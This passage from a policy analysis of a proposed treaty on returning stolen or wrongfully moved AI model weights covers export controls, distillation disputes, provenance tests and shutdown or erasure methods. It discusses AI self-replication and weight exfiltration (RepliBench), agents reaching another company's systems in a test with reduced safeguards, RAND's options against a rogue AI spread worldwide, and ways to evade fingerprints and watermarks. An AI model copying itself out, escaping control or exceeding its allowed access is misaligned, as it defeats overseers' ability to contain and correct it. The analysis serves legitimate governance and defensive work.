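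Catch-all controls fill part of the gap by covering unlisted software or technology destined for nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, or for military use in a country under a UN arms embargo. They depend on where the model is going and how it will be used there, so a transfer to an ordinary company in a friendly country may need no licence, however capable the model is. SIPRI adds that states interpret the criteria differently and that some companies don't realise they are exporters. Enforcement is also hard, because weights sent over a network don't go through customs, and investigators may need a forensic audit to prove that a transfer took place.

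A treaty would need its own description of the models it covers, rather than simply borrowing these national lists. This could be a computing threshold like the one in the 2025 rule, though a fixed number would soon go out of date. The treaty would also have to require courts to enforce other countries' export rules, because these are public laws, and courts have traditionally been reluctant to enforce another country's public laws.

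The treaty should protect companies from export rules issued after their models have moved. If breaching any export rule made a movement wrongful, a government could issue a sweeping order and then demand the return of models that had left lawfully the year before. Requiring states to notify each other of their licensing rules in advance would prevent this. It would also exclude a case like Manus, which moved more than a year before China proposed listing agent technology. Manus would fall outside the treaty anyway because it had no frontier weights.

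### Models that copy themselves

An AI system that copied its own weights onto a foreign server would not have broken any contract or export law, because a model is not a person with legal duties. The definition can still cover this case, because the only test is whether anyone with authority agreed to the move.

RepliBench, published by Britain's AI Security Institute in April 2025, tests some of the skills a model would need to replicate itself. Its 20 groups of tasks involve getting computing power and money, copying weights out, installing a copy elsewhere and keeping it running. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the strongest model tested, had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts in 15 of the 20 groups, and in nine groups on the hardest versions of the tasks. The institute later reported that leading models' success rate in its self-replication tests rose from about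 5 per cent in 2023 to about 60 per cent in 2025.

The institute told the models to attempt the tasks, so these results measure ability, not inclination. It tested the steps separately, in simplified environments with weak defences, and the models struggled to pass identity checks and to set up copies that would last. The institute did not think the models of early 2025 could credibly replicate themselves in the real world. But Claude 3.7 Sonnet is now several generations old, and its failures are weak evidence of what the models of late 2026 can do.

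No public incident in 2026 appears to have involved a model moving its own weights out of a developer's control. Companies have, however, disclosed attacks by agents on other people's computers. In July OpenAI revealed that several of its models had reached Hugging Face's production systems while running with reduced safeguards in a test environment the company believed was isolated. Meta disclosed that its AI had hacked another company in August. Woodward and Rogoyski object to press reports that OpenAI's models had "gone rogue", and blame the people who reduced the safeguards and failed to isolate the test.

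A treaty on return would not apply in such a case, because the agents acted on someone else's computers through a network while the weights apparently stayed with OpenAI. If the victim had been abroad, its government would have needed the United States to stop a model running on American soil. The injured state would then be asking the state of origin to act, which reverses the usual roles. Ordinary cooperation against computer crime seems a better fit. A borderline case is an agent that leaves software on a foreign machine to keep sending questions to the model at home. Deleting that software would be sensible, although the software is not a copy of the model.

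If a model ever copied itself abroad, its developer might well be at fault for not containing it, but waiting for proof would delay the response when speed matters most. A rule like the hazard clause in the space objects agreement would postpone arguments about blame and cost until the copy was safe.

### Should distillation count?

Whether to count distillation as a wrongful movement would be the most politically consequential choice in a treaty's definition. In a letter to two US senators dated 10 June 2026, Anthropic accused operators affiliated with Alibaba of holding more than 28.8 million exchanges with Claude through almost 25,000 fraudulent accounts between 22 April and 5 June, according to Reuters. That is nearly twice the volume Anthropic had attributed to DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax together in February.

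In July, White House science and technology director Michael Kratsios alleged that Moonshot AI had used Anthropic's Fable 5 to develop Kimi K3. In September, NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) widened the charge to six Chinese firms: DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. The three American agencies allege that these firms extracted billions of tokens from American models, "likely with Chinese government awareness", and that distillation is the core of how they build their own models.

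Moonshot denied the accusations, according to *Ce este „Kimi K3”, noul model chinez de inteligență artificială*, Antena 3's Romanian version of a CNN report. Alibaba did not immediately respond to Reuters. China's commerce ministry responded on the industry's behalf, calling the charges unsupported by evidence or law and saying that many American companies distil Chinese models (*Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question*, translated by the American research centre CSET). After the September advisory, the ministry described distillation as "a normal technical and commercial issue", according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026). CSET points out the tension between the ministry's denial that Chinese firms distilled American models and its defence of the practice as widespread.

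The American evidence also has gaps. *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) reports that researchers found the distillation claims poorly supported. *White House accuses China's Moonshot AI of stealing US technology* (Hamit, 2026) reports that some experts doubted Fable 5 could have been the main source of Kimi K3's abilities, given how little time separated the two models. Anthropic's shutdown had also kept Fable 5 out of use until the start of July, about two weeks before Moonshot released Kimi K3.

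The September advisory is more specific, but parts of it are careless. It lists GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled by mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. R1 came out in early 2025 and OpenAI did not release GPT-5 until that August, so R1 could not have used it, though a later version of V3 might have. The advisory also lists gpt-oss-20b, one of OpenAI's own open-weight models, among those that Moonshot allegedly distilled. These problems do not disprove the broader allegation, but they suggest that a foreign court would want to see the underlying records before ordering anyone to delete a model.

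One argument for including distillation in the treaty is that it happens often, while the theft of weights is rare. In April 2026 Mahmood told the House select committee on China that distillation belongs with theft and espionage as a way of acquiring American AI. If the September advisory is right, distillation also gives companies much of what theft would, namely shorter development times and lower training costs.

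A distilled model contains none of the original's weights, and many uses of distillation are uncontroversial. Toner (2026) told a Senate hearing that Google makes its Gemini Flash models by distilling larger Gemini models, and that academics often distil companies' models for research. Kratsios accepts such uses but objects to distillation that is large-scale, covert and industrial. According to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026), this distinction could let Washington act against Chinese companies without restricting open-weight models broadly. But a court would have no obvious threshold for applying it. It is unclear, for example, whether a million exchanges would count as industrial, or whether a researcher who uses a second account would be acting covertly.

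Unauthorised distillation at scale usually breaks a company's terms of use, but Osmonbekov (2026) notes that current American export controls do not cover it. It would be strange for a treaty to oblige China to delete a model for conduct that American export law doesn't forbid. Anthropic's letter asked Congress to close loopholes in the chip controls, penalise the Chinese labs responsible and help American labs share information. Anthropic has not asked for a treaty requiring deletion.

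Distillation should probably count as a wrongful movement when a thief distils stolen weights into a new model and then deletes the originals. A treaty could cover models distilled from a wrongfully held copy and exclude those distilled through a developer's public service. This is an inference, and the distinction would be hard to enforce, but it would close the most obvious loophole without making every breach of a website's terms a dispute between states.

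A treaty should also exclude the resale of access to AI systems. *Inside the Black Market for America's Artificial Intelligence* (Feldman, 2026) describes an office in Beijing where about six tenants sell access to Claude and ChatGPT by passing customers' requests through accounts registered abroad. The weights never reach Beijing, and the developers, who ban this resale, can close the accounts themselves.

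### Which state is the state of origin?

Suppose a company has its head office in country A, trained a model in B, and serves customers from data centres in C. An employee copies the weights from a server in C and takes them to D. At least three states might ask D for the model.

| Possible rule | Who could claim | In its favour | Against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's head office | A | Anyone can look it up | A company can move its head office |
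| Place of training | B | Later moves cannot change it | B may only have rented out the computers, and training may span several countries |
| Where the taken copy was stored | C | The logs and witnesses are probably there | The company may have chosen C for cheap electricity |
| Whose licensing rule the move broke | Any of them | Fits unlicensed exports | Favours the state with the broadest laws |
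| Where people controlled access to the weights just before the move | Usually A | Closest to a child's habitual residence | Needs evidence, and several offices may share control |

A model's place of training is fixed, which is an advantage in a basis for claims, but it may have little connection to who has an interest in the model. Kratsios alleged that Moonshot had used servers in Thailand, possibly to train its models. If Kimi K3 was trained there, and if Moonshot had kept the weights secret, a rule based on place of training could have let Thailand ask for the return of a Chinese company's model.

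Giving the claim only to the state where the weights were stored is also a poor rule. If officials in C seized the data centre and sent the weights to an ally, C would be both the wrongdoer and the only state with the right to complain. The rule would also let a thief choose the claimant by stealing from the company's data centre in the country least likely to help.

The place of control is probably the best main test of which state can claim a model. Judges could ask where the people who authorised use of the weights worked and where the company managed its access keys. They could presume that this was the company's head office unless someone showed otherwise. The test would apply to the moment just before the disputed transfer, so that a company could not change the answer by moving. For unlicensed exports, the state of control would also have to be the state whose licensing rule was broken.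 Otherwise, a country with very broad export laws could claim models from all over the world because they once ran on its chips.

No test will work in an emergency, because the facts may take weeks to establish. Any of the three states could therefore have the right to ask D for a short freeze, while only the state of origin could ask for return or deletion. If A and C both asked, D could freeze the copy once and let them settle the remaining questions between themselves.

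### Should the firm or the state hold the claim?

The 1995 convention on cultural objects lets owners claim for theft but allows only states to claim for illegal export. This division suits AI models quite well. After a theft, the developer knows which weights it lost and can act the same day. In an export case, the developer may be the wrongdoer, so it is poorly placed to bring the claim.

Even in a theft, the developer might not want to bring a claim. It could fear bad publicity or losing customers in the host state, or accept a secret payment from the thief. The danger to the public would remain, so the state of origin should be able to claim when the company doesn't. But a government might also drop a strong claim in exchange for a trade concession, or stay silent because pursuing it would reveal how its spies had found the copy. Giving both the developer and the state of origin a right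 to claim for theft would allow either to act if the other doesn't.

A company with a right to claim could also use it to harm a competitor. A large developer might accuse a start-up founded by its former engineers of wrongfully moving an AI system, and ask a court to freeze the start-up's servers. Even if the claim failed, the start-up could miss a product launch or run out of money. Courts in many countries make applicants for urgent orders promise to compensate the other side if the order proves unjustified. A treaty could require the same promise from companies, backed by a deposit large enough to matter to a developer worth hundreds of billions of dollars.

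If a model has copied itself across a border, the host state should be free to stop it on discovery, even if no one has made a claim. CITES similarly lets a state seize illegally traded wildlife without a request from another government.

### Grounds for refusing a request

A host state might refuse a request on five grounds, by analogy with the treaties on returning children and goods: consent, long delay, danger to services that depend on the model, preservation of evidence, and human rights. No AI treaty contains any of these grounds, so any account of how they would work is inference. As under the child abduction convention, the party resisting the request should have to prove the ground, and the court should usually be able to grant the request even if the ground is proved.

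Consent is the simplest ground for refusing a request. A developer that approved a transfer, or learned of it and accepted payment, should not later be able to call it theft. In an export-control case, the developer's agreement is irrelevant, and only a licence or waiver from the government would count. The obvious risk is a consent document produced after the dispute begins, perhaps signed by a local subsidiary whose managers the host state can arrest. A founder barred from leaving the country, as two of Manus's leaders were, might also sign under pressure. To prevent this, courts could ignore any consent that the developer's head office did not record before the request.

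Long delay is a harder ground for refusal to carry over from child abduction cases, where it matters because children settle into a new home. A model doesn't settle, but businesses may come to rely on it, and removing it protects the public less once openly available models have caught up. A time limit measured from the theft would reward hiding the model, so the limit should run from the day the claimant learned where the copy was. It should stop running when the claimant files, or the host state could defeat the claim by stalling. Claimants can also abuse delay. A developer might stay silent while a rival builds a product on disputed weights, then file a claim just before the rival's public share offering.

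A sudden shutdown can hurt people who depend on a model, as Anthropic's customers found in June 2026. If a hospital had unknowingly bought a service built on stolen weights, switching it off overnight could harm patients. But a company that feared a request could create this danger on purpose, by offering its stolen model to hospitals and power companies at a very low price and then citing their dependence in court. This ground for refusal should therefore postpone a shutdown only for as long as the service needs to switch to another model. Meanwhile, the court could forbid new customers and further copying.

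A copy of the model may also have to stay in the host state for a while as evidence. Prosecutors may need it, and so may the defendant, to show that it is a different model from the one claimed. Unlike a car held as evidence, a frontier model in a police laboratory could be very useful to other parts of the government. A state could open an investigation, let its engineers study the model, and never bring charges. Keeping only one sealed copy, on a device with no network connection and with each state holding a key, would reduce the temptation to do this. A judge would need to review the case every few months and order the copy destroyed once the investigation stalled.

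Human rights are the most open-ended ground for refusal. A government could use a return request to pursue a dissident engineer, or to obtain the records of everyone who had used a model to discuss banned subjects. It might even license exports so strictly that any model that would criticise the government counted as illegally exported. A host state should be able to refuse return requests in all these cases.

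A host state could misuse a human rights exception by claiming that its citizens' freedom of information required access to a stolen frontier model. Article 20 of the child abduction convention, which allows refusal on human rights grounds, has rarely been used, partly because it is narrow. An AI treaty could keep its own exception narrow by requiring the court to name the people at risk, the right at stake and the part of the request that threatens it. If the threat comes from the user records, the host state could withhold those and still delete the weights.

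## Proving that a model found abroad is the one that was taken

All these grounds for refusal assume that the system abroad is the claimant's model. The company running it may say that it trained the model itself. The claimant then needs evidence that a foreign court will accept, and the strength of that evidence depends mostly on whether anyone can examine the suspect model's weights.

### An identical file

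A stolen model is easiest to identify if the thief has not altered its weights file. Investigators can then use a cryptographic hash, a short string of characters calculated from a file's contents. The widely used SHA-256 method produces a 256-bit hash from a file of any size. The developer calculates the hash of its own weights file, and officials abroad do the same for the file on the suspect server. They then compare the two hashes, so neither side has to show its weights to the other. If the hashes match, the files are almost certainly identical, because the chance of two different files sharing a hash by accident is about one in 10^77.

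A hash can show that two files are identical, but not that they are similar. If a thief changes one weight out of a trillion, the model works as well as before, but its hash is completely different. Saving the file in another format also changes the hash. Officials could hash each layer separately so that untouched layers still matched, but the thief could defeat this by changing every weight slightly. Hashes are therefore useful mainly against careless thieves and people who downloaded a leaked copy and never altered it.

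### Comparing two sets of weights

Further training changes most of a model's weights but usually leaves much of their arrangement intact. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed et al., 2025) bases a statistical test on this. The null hypothesis, the assumption being tested, is that the two models were trained independently from separate sets of random weights. The test produces a p-value, the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if the null hypothesis is true. A tiny p-value is strong evidence against independent training.

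Each layer of a language model contains thousands of small computing units, in an order determined by the model's random starting weights. Researchers can test whether one model derives from another by pairing the units of one with the most similar units of the other. If it does, unit 1 generally pairs with unit 1, unit 2 with unit 2, and so on, whereas the units of unrelated models pair in random order. Five units would all match in sequence by chance once in 120 attempts, and thousands of units practically never would.

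The test statistic is Spearman's rank correlation, which measures how closely the two orders agree:

r = 1 − 6Σd² / (h(h² − 1))

Here h is the number of units in the layer, and d is the difference between a unit's position in the first model and its partner's position in the second. The value of r is 1 for a perfect sequence and close to 0 for a random one. A standard formula converts r into a p-value for each layer, and the researchers combine these into a single p-value.

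The researchers tried the test on 21 public models with the same architecture, which made 210 pairs. It correctly identified all 69 related pairs, including some with a model that had been trained on a further 750 billion tokens, more than a third of what Meta used to train the original. The researchers also trained two models with the same data and architecture but different random starting weights, and the test found no link between them. That would matter in court, because a company could otherwise attribute any resemblance to developers all training on the same internet data.

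A thief can defeat the basic test by shuffling the units in a layer, which puts the pairs in random order without changing any of the model's answers. Zhu and colleagues therefore designed a second version. Each unit has two sets of incoming weights, and the thief must shuffle both sets in the same way to keep the model working. The second version pairs the units using one set, pairs them again using the other, and checks whether the two pairings agree. It still worked after the researchers had retrained individual layers from scratch. It also showed which layers of a Llama model Meta had used to make a smaller, pruned one. The p-values from this version are not mathematically exact, although they behaved as they should on 141 pairs of unrelated models.

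A newer method, described in *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (Tang, Wu and colleagues, 2026), puts the same 200 texts through two models and compares how much each layer changes the model's internal representation of each text. In tests on 56 models from seven families, including merged, compressed and further-trained versions, the method recognised all 98 related pairs and wrongly matched none of the 672 unrelated ones. It also recognised a model of 7 billion weights after other researchers had pruned it to 1.3 billion.

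In the same experiment, three rival methods wrongly matched between 71 and 100 per cent of the unrelated pairs. They compare the representations themselves, which can be similar even in models that developers trained separately. An expert witness using one of these methods could honestly report a similarity of 0.75 between two unrelated models. A treaty would probably have to specify which tests count, or at least require each expert to show how the chosen test performs on unrelated models.

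Even a very strong match doesn't prove theft. A test by Zhu and colleagues confirmed that Miqu-70B, a leaked model from Mistral, derives from Meta's Llama 2. Anyone who lawfully built on Llama 2 would therefore have a model related to Miqu-70B without having had access to it. A claimant whose model has a public ancestor must show that the suspect model shares something the ancestor lacks. The test also doesn't show which of two related models came first.

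Weight comparison can't detect a model distilled from stolen weights either, because a distilled model usually starts from different weights.

### Judging a model by its answers

A host that refuses to open its servers may still sell access to the model, so the claimant can query it as a customer. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena, 2025) describes a test that sends random prompts to a suspect model and counts how often its next token matches that of the supposed parent. The test also compares the suspect with unrelated "control" models, and classes it as derived only if it agrees with the parent significantly more often than with any control. On two collections with over 600 models in total, the method found 80 to 90 per cent of the derived models, and 5 to 10 per cent of its positive findings were wrong.

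If the suspect model and its supposed parent both specialise in writing software and the control models don't, similarity due to that shared specialty will look like descent. The claimant therefore shouldn't be the only party choosing the controls.

Shared mistakes are better evidence than shared correct answers that two models are related. In *Stemma*, Zhang, Safronov and Martin (2026) look for multiple-choice questions to which the original model consistently gives a wrong answer that unrelated models rarely give. They put 40 such questions to the suspect model. On 770 pairs drawn from 56 models, they detected 87.8 per cent of the related pairs at a threshold that wrongly flagged 1 per cent of the unrelated ones.

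Four older methods detected between 7 and 19 per cent at the same threshold. They included Nikolić and colleagues' method and one from *Reading Between the Lines* (2025), which had evaluated it mainly on a shared benchmark of 149 model instances. Much of the poor performance came from differences in prompt format. When Zhang and colleagues used the same plain format throughout, the best older method detected 82 per cent. But a host controls the prompt format of its own service, so it could cause such failures deliberately.

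Zhang and colleagues assume that the host is not trying to evade the test. They accept that a host could alter its model's answers if it knew where the questions came from, and suggest using private questions instead. They also warn against using the scores as the sole basis for enforcement.

A claimant that recorded the order of its training data can also test whether a suspect model derives from its own. Language models retain texts seen late in training better than those seen early. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) checks whether the suspect model predicts the claimant's later training texts better than its earlier ones. If the claimant shuffled its data at random, an unrelated model should show no such pattern. Across over 40 further-trained models, the p-value was about one in 100 million or lower for all but six.

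The researchers can calculate this test's false-positive rate exactly, unlike that of most tests of this kind. However, the claimant must let an examiner use part of its training data, which a developer facing copyright lawsuits over that data may not want to do.

### Marks planted in advance

Developers can also prepare for theft by planting a mark in the model. The simplest is a secret question to which the model gives a strange answer, such as a particular string of random characters. *LLM Fingerprinting via Semantically Conditioned Watermarks* (Gloaguen, Staab and colleagues, 2025) found that such marks often disappear after further training or compression. A thief can also block strange questions and answers.

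A statistical watermark is harder to remove because it runs through everything the model writes. At each step, a secret key divides the possible next tokens into a "green" and a "red" group, and the model slightly favours green ones. A reader notices nothing, but anyone with the key can count the green tokens. *From Models to Services* (2026), an overview of security for hosted models, gives the usual test:

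z = (G − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ))

T is the number of tokens in the text, G is the number of green ones, and γ is the share that would be green by chance. If γ is one half and a text of 200 tokens contains 130 green ones, z is about 4.2. An unmarked model would produce a score at least that high in roughly one in 90,000 texts.

The developer's server normally adds the watermark as the model writes, so a thief who takes only the weights gets a model without it. Gloaguen and colleagues instead trained the watermark into the weights, and only for answers in French, which makes it harder for a thief to notice. They detected it in all 25 ordinary deployment scenarios they tested, including further training, pruning and compression, and in five where an adversary tried to defeat it. The three models were small, with at most 8 billion weights, and fully reliable detection took about 1,000 questions.

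Merging is a harder test because it mixes the marked weights with those of other models. The planted fingerprint described in *From Bits to Beliefs* (2026) remained fully verifiable after merging, while several competing marks disappeared. The fingerprint encodes a message in the meaning of the model's answers and uses error correction, so small changes in wording do little damage.

*WoE Wrote It?* (2026) proposes a watermark for identifying stolen weights. It applies to models that route each token through a few of their many sub-networks, and it should let a developer recognise the model's text without any access to the thief's service. The watermark is also meant to identify models distilled from the stolen one. This could cause a legal problem, because a rival that had only distilled the developer's public service might pick up the mark too. If the treaty excluded such models, the claimant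 would need other evidence that the weights had left its control.

A watermark doesn't help if the thief takes the weights before the developer adds it. *From Models to Services* also notes that adversaries who can query a watermarked model may learn to remove the watermark or imitate it. An imitation could make an innocent company look guilty.

### How many innocent systems would a test flag?

Even a test that wrongly flags only 1 per cent of unrelated systems can produce mostly false matches when stolen models are rare. If officials test 1,000 systems and only one is the stolen model, they will flag about ten unrelated systems and probably the stolen one. At Zhang and colleagues' detection rate of 87.8 per cent, the chance that any particular flagged system is the stolen model is only about 8 per cent.

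| Innocent systems wrongly flagged | Expected number among 999 | Chance that a flagged system is the stolen one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 10 | 8% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 | 47% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.1 | 90% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.01 | 99% |

The figures in the table are optimistic because they hold the test's detection rate constant as the threshold gets stricter. A court that might order a company to delete its main product should want something close to the bottom row.

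Most published experiments are too small to show that a test is that accurate. Tang and colleagues' test made no errors on 672 unrelated pairs, but even if the pairs were all independent, that would only make it likely that the true error rate is below about 1 in 220. *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (2026) criticises most existing methods for relying on thresholds set by experience and offering no rigorous guarantee. Zhu and colleagues' basic test and Kuditipudi and colleagues' method avoid this problem by giving exact p-values, provided that their assumptions about training hold.

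Zhu and colleagues also did not test their method on models as large as Kimi K3. Their largest models had 70 billion weights, one-fortieth as many. The method may work at least as well on a bigger model, which has more units to compare, but a court would want to see it tested at that size.

Even when a test gives a p-value of one in 100 million, the chance of a mistake is far higher, because someone may have labelled a drive wrongly or tested the wrong file. Two laboratories should therefore repeat the test separately.

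Officials should use quick tests to narrow down the candidates and a weight comparison to decide. Zhang and colleagues' test takes under a minute once the questions are ready, so officials could apply it to 1,000 public services and then seek access to the ten or so that it flagged. If other evidence already gave investigators an even chance of being right about one server, a positive result from a test with a 1 per cent false-positive rate would raise that to about 99 per cent.

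### How anyone would notice

The developer may notice first, if its logs show an unexplained transfer of a terabyte or more. A cloud company could then look for a customer who received a file of about that size and rented servers large enough to run the model. The company's records may identify the customer and the machines but not the model running on them, particularly if the customer encrypts the file.

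Staff can also provide evidence. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, expect whistleblower programmes and staff interviews to be effective for checking many kinds of claim about AI. For example, an engineer could report that their employer suddenly has a frontier model it did not train.

If the model is offered as a public service, customers might also notice that it is surprisingly good for a small company's model, or that it has the same odd habits as a well-known one. If it says it is Claude, that is weak evidence, since it may have learned to do so from text on the internet. Kuditipudi and colleagues can test published text without access to the model that wrote it. One version of their test needs only a few hundred tokens, but the developer must repeat the last part of its training several times with the data in a different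 order. If that part were one per cent of training, each repeat would cost about $780,000 for a model with GPT-4's reported training cost. Another version needs no retraining but requires several hundred thousand tokens of text.

None of this would reveal an intelligence service that used a stolen model only inside its own buildings. The state of origin would have to learn of this use from its own spies or a defector. A weight comparison would help protect these sources, because the court could rely on the match without hearing how investigators chose the server. But someone would still have to get access to that server.

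### Comparing models without handing them over

The best evidence requires access to both models, which neither side wants to grant. The claimant has already lost one copy of its weights and would be reluctant to send another to a foreign court. The host, which may be innocent and have valuable weights of its own, would not want a competitor's engineers on its servers.

A neutral examiner could take both models into a sealed laboratory, run a test the parties had agreed on, and release only the result. Scher and Thiergart discuss a similar idea, a data centre that rival states trust not to leak sensitive information, but call mutually trusted computing infrastructure "a tall order". A laboratory holding frontier models from several countries would also be a very attractive target for theft.

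It would be safer to move a fingerprint of the claimant's model than its weights. Tang and colleagues' fingerprint takes up less than 0.3 megabytes, about one five-millionth the size of Kimi K3's weights. An examiner could bring the claimant's fingerprint and the 200 test texts to the host's premises, run the texts through the suspect model there, and leave with only a similarity score. The examiner would have to keep the texts secret, because the method assumes that the thief doesn't know them, and should use new ones for each case.

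The host could cheat by presenting a different model. To guard against this, the examiner could put the same questions to the host's public service and to the file on the server, and check that the answers agree. If the host did not offer the model publicly, the examiner might have to inspect the machines and watch the host's staff load the file.

Hardware could replace some of this trust. In confidential computing, a protected part of the processor runs only code that both sides have approved, and neither side can read the other's data. Scher and Thiergart thought in 2024 that basic versions would soon be available for evaluating AI models, but that existing chips might not withstand an attack by a well-resourced state. Those chips may be good enough for a dispute between two companies, but probably not for one between the United States and China.

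Cryptographic methods also let two parties calculate a result together without revealing their data to each other. These methods are slow for terabytes of weights, but should be manageable for comparing two small fingerprints. They still wouldn't show that the host had calculated its fingerprint from the right model.

### A register of fingerprints

A fingerprint is more convincing if the claimant deposited it before the dispute. Otherwise, the claimant might have designed the test after studying the suspect model, or the host might say that it had the model first. A confidential register would record the date of deposit, and the claimant would not have to send its weights to anyone when it made a claim.

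*AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024) proposes national registers of frontier models. Developers would have to register each model before deployment and review the entry twice a year. Each entry would include the model's size, the computing power used in training, the type and source of the training data, and the model's security measures. Governments would keep the registers secure and largely confidential, and make them compatible with international standards. Businesses that use a frontier model would have to check that it was registered, which could expose an unregistered stolen copy.

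The proposed list of contents doesn't include fingerprints. A treaty could add a hash of the weights file, one or more fingerprints with their secret test texts, and the key to any watermark. It would also need an earlier registration deadline, because someone could steal a model after training but before deployment. A deadline a few days after training ends would cover most of that period, and developers could add an entry for each major version.

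Some developers would worry that the register could expose their test texts. A leaked fingerprint is much less harmful than leaked weights, but a thief who obtained the texts could train a stolen model to pass as an unrelated one. Each government could therefore hold the full entries for its own developers and give other states only a hash of each entry. In a dispute, the developer would disclose the entry to the examiner, who could check it against the hash to confirm that nobody had changed it since the deposit.

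## Removing or shutting down a model and checking that it was done

If the fingerprints match, a court in the host state may order the model's removal. The likely steps can be inferred from how data centres normally work. Much depends on who controls the machines: a cloud company, the owner of a private or state data centre, or many people who each have a copy.

### A commercial cloud

A model is probably easiest to shut down on a commercial cloud, because the cloud company controls the machines and usually has no stake in the customer's model. Its staff would first block the customer's outgoing traffic, so that nobody could send a copy elsewhere once the servers began to shut down. They would then save the logs, lock the customer out, and stop every machine running the model in every region.

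Shutting down a machine clears the weights from its processors' memory, which needs power to hold data, but the weights file stays in storage. There may also be copies on the servers' local disks, in snapshots (saved images of a disk), in older versions of the file, and in automatic backups in another region. Cloud companies often keep deleted data for days or weeks so that customers can undo mistakes. A removal order should name each of these places and set a date by which the last backup must be gone.

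Encryption can make removal faster. If the provider encrypted every copy of the model with one key, it can make them all unreadable at once, including forgotten backups, by destroying the key. Destroying the key doesn't work if the customer kept a copy of it or has an unencrypted copy of the model. If the customer encrypted the files itself, the provider can't tell which files contain the model and may have to delete the whole account, including lawful business records.

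The provider's logs may show that a file as large as the weights left the account before the freeze. The provider can then report when the file left and perhaps where it went, but can't delete that copy.

### A private or state data centre

When a company owns its servers, police or inspectors have to go to the site to remove the model or shut it down, or supervise the company's staff as they do it. Scher and Thiergart describe two ways to shut down the chips. The operator can cut off the whole site's main and backup power. If outsiders know what generators the site has, they can check this from the power it draws and perhaps by thermal imaging. The operator can also unplug only the AI chips, which inspectors can confirm by camera or in person. This check can be very simple because the chips need racks, cooling and network equipment to work, so inspectors can see that chips stacked on a table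 aren't running.

Cutting the power to a whole site also stops everything else there. Partly for this reason, Scher and Thiergart want AI data centres to be separate from other computing and from sensitive military sites.

Cutting the power doesn't erase a model's weights, so officials would have to search for copies on the shared storage, the disks in each server, the backup tapes, the old drives awaiting disposal and the engineers' workstations. Kimi K3's weights take up 1.56 terabytes, which would fit on a portable drive the size of a phone, so an employee could also have a copy in a desk or at home.

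If the government runs the data centre itself, the local police are unlikely to force their way in, and foreign inspectors will see only what the government shows them. Scher and Thiergart are hopeful about verification because physical access can often make up for immature technology, but that doesn't help if the state refuses access.

### Copies on many machines

If a thief publishes the weights, or a model copies itself widely, no single operator can remove every copy. Hosting platforms can take down the file and block new uploads with the same hash. Cloud companies can search their own machines for it, and police in each country can seize the servers they know about. But people who have already downloaded the file will still have it. Gomes notes that free tools such as Ollama and LM Studio let people run compressed models on consumer hardware, where cloud companies cannot monitor them.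 Taking a model as large as Kimi K3 off the big platforms and clouds would still greatly reduce its use.

In *AI Emergency Preparedness*, Wasil, Smith and colleagues (2024) warn that the leak or theft of a powerful model's weights may severely weaken the US government's ability to respond. They recommend having protections for the weights in place before such models exist, and preparing response plans with agreed triggers and regular drills.

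### RAND's study of global options

A system that kept copying itself would be even harder to remove, because it could return to machines that officials had just cleared. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, a RAND study (Vermeer, 2025), assumes that such a system has spread around the world, or is about to, and poses an imminent and catastrophic threat to people and to the US government. It considers three options that might have global reach and that the United States might carry out alone at short notice. It leaves out local measures such as cutting power to data centres.

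One option is to detonate nuclear warheads high above the Earth, so that the electromagnetic pulse damages electronics on the ground. Vermeer estimates that each pulse would be strong over only about 100,000 square kilometres, so covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150 detonations. Buildings would shield much of the equipment inside them, and nobody can find out how well the attack would work without carrying it out. It could also wreck the power grids that people would need to fight back, and other nuclear states might take it for a first strike and retaliate.

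Another option is to shut down the internet, which might stop the system from spreading and coordinating its copies. The United States could try to disrupt the routing between networks, disable the servers at the root of the domain name system, or disconnect major exchanges and undersea cables. The root servers may be the most practical target, because nine of the 12 organisations that run them have their headquarters in the United States. However, other servers keep copies of the root data, so most lookups would fail only after about a day, and a capable system might not need domain names at all. The internet also has too many alternative routes for anyone to cut them all quickly. Even a partial shutdown would disrupt finance, public safety and industrial control, and would contain the system without deleting it.

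The third option is to fight the system with specialised AI tools. Vermeer describes "digital vermin", which would spread between machines and use up the computing power the system needs, and a "hunter/killer" AI that would find and delete its copies. These tools would do less damage to infrastructure, but they are speculative and might themselves escape control. Restrictions that keep a hunter/killer AI under control could also make it too weak to defeat the system.

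Vermeer concludes that existing technical tools are unlikely to be reliable or effective against a system that has spread worldwide, though he thinks AI tools are more promising than the other two options. He says that preventing such a crisis is paramount, and that governments should plan and coordinate beforehand so that rapid local, regional and national responses are possible. He calls the analysis preliminary.

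### Proof of secure erasure

In a more ordinary case, an inspector checks one server whose owner says the model is gone. A list of the server's files proves little, because the owner controls the software that produces the list.

A proof of secure erasure gives better evidence. Bursuc, Mauw and colleagues (2024), in *Software-Based Memory Erasure with relaxed isolation requirements*, define it as a protocol that gives a verifier evidence that a device erased its memory while the protocol was running. It works by leaving no room for the old data. Applied to a server, it could go like this:

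1. The inspector disconnects the server from all other machines and establishes how much writable memory it has, including its drives.
2. The inspector's computer sends enough random data to fill all of it. To store the data, the server must overwrite everything it held, including any weights.
3. Only then does the inspector's computer send a secret key.
4. The server uses the key and all the random data to calculate a short answer.
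5. The inspector's computer, which kept the random data, does the same calculation and compares the answers.

The server must receive the key only after all the random data, because if it had the key from the start, it could process the data as they arrived, discard them and keep the weights. *Empirical Evaluation of Memory-Erasure Protocols* (2025) describes such a protocol, but notes that its security proof is informal and doesn't specify what conditions the calculation must satisfy.

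In a simpler version, described in *Secure Memory Erasure in the Presence of Man-in-the-Middle Attackers* (2019), the device sends all the random data back. A device that secretly kept k bits of old data would have no room for k of the random bits and would have to guess them:

chance of passing = 2^−k

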